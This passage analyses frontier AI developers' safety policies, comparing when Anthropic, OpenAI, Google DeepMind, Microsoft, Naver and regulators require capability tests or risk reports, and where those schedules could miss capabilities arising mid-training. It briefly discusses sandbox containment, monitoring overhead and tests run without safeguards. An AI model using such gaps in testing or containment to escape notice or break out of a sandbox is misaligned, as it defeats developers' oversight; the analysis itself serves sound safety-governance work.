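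Anthropic also planned to track effective compute on a weighted mixture of datasets from fields such as coding and science. An average like this can change smoothly while one skill jumps, as the overall loss did in the 500-subtask example. The trigger was meant to flag models that had become notably more capable, so it wasn't designed to detect when a model stopped doing something useful, such as refusing dangerous requests.

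Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, instead requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models in public use on a date no more than 30 days before publication, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

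With six months between reports, a risk that arose just after one coverage date could go unreported for up to seven months, unless one of the rules for separate analyses applied. The 30-day rule can shorten this considerably, but the 30 days begin when Anthropic recognises the greater risk, not when the model acquires the capability. The policy handles temporary use of a model better than the formula d/D implies, because if Anthropic starts using a high-risk model internally and withdraws it between two reports, the next report must still review that decision.

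But the timing rules apply to models in use and don't set an interval for tests during training. If a capability appears over a few hundred training steps, a report every three to six months can show only that the finished model has it.

Anthropic tests models before they are finished. Its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities, so the company spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before making it widely available to staff. This was its first such review, and it shows that results from an intermediate model can change a decision. But a 24-hour check leaves little time for the assessments that the Frontier Model Forum expects to take days or weeks.

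The results in the card come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. Anthropic also ran some of the dangerous-capability tests on a version without safeguards, which reduces the risk that refusals hid a skill. But outsiders can't tell from final scores whether the model gained a capability abruptly or lost another one during training.

### Other companies' rules

METR compared the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Nine had rules about when or how often to test. The table shows some of these alongside the two Anthropic policies and the EU Code:

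| Rules | When to test or report | Longest interval allowed |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Code of Practice | Lighter tests at trigger points, full assessment before release | None stated for the lighter tests |
| Anthropic, 2025 | After enough growth in capability or enough new methods | Fourfold effective compute or six months of improvements |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Regular reports on models in use, with extra analyses for riskier ones | Six months between reports |
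| OpenAI, version 2 | Before deployment, and at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts suggest severe risk during development | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | At various moments in development, including before the first external release | None stated |
| Microsoft | During and after pretraining, and before deployment | Six months |
| Naver | Quarterly, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold | Three months, as a goal |

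None of these rules sets an interval in training steps. An entire training run can take less than six months, so a calendar limit alone does little to ensure testing during the run. Microsoft's requirement to test during pretraining is more useful, but a single test would satisfy it. Amazon also commits to testing during training but doesn't give an interval.

Google DeepMind may run tests when a pretraining or post-training run ends. Tests at that point can catch a capability that lasts, but could easily miss a temporary drop early in the run. The company also reassesses a new version of a model when it finds meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, so a fall in performance would not trigger a reassessment.

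OpenAI's policy lets it choose a checkpoint to test during development, but only if its forecasts and threat analysis already suggest a severe risk. This could avoid many unnecessary tests. However, it gives the least protection against a sudden gain that nobody predicted, when regular testing would be most valuable.

California's SB 53 has a limitation similar to that of the reporting rules, because it lets the developer decide which checkpoints to test. METR notes that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

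### OpenAI's changes in 2026

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its policy and that new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%. If quick tests at checkpoints add less than 1%, their overhead is small by comparison.

Confirming that a model has a dangerous capability can take time, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the upcoming model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that threshold can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Two weeks later, on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed after further tests that the model met the threshold. Even a test at every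 training step would not have given an immediate answer. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for Critical capabilities during development, not only at release, so work on them would have to start at the preliminary evidence for them to be in place in time.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Developers would then have to decide during the run whether to go on, which few of the other rules require. OpenAI calls full safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) an aspiration and is still working on a framework. How much the proposal helps will depend on how often a run has to stop for this decision and how thoroughly the developer tests the model each time.

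According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company contains models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research, and relies on alignment tests and close monitoring before and during internal use. A sandbox can limit the harm even from a capability that no test has found yet, as long as the model can't break out of it.
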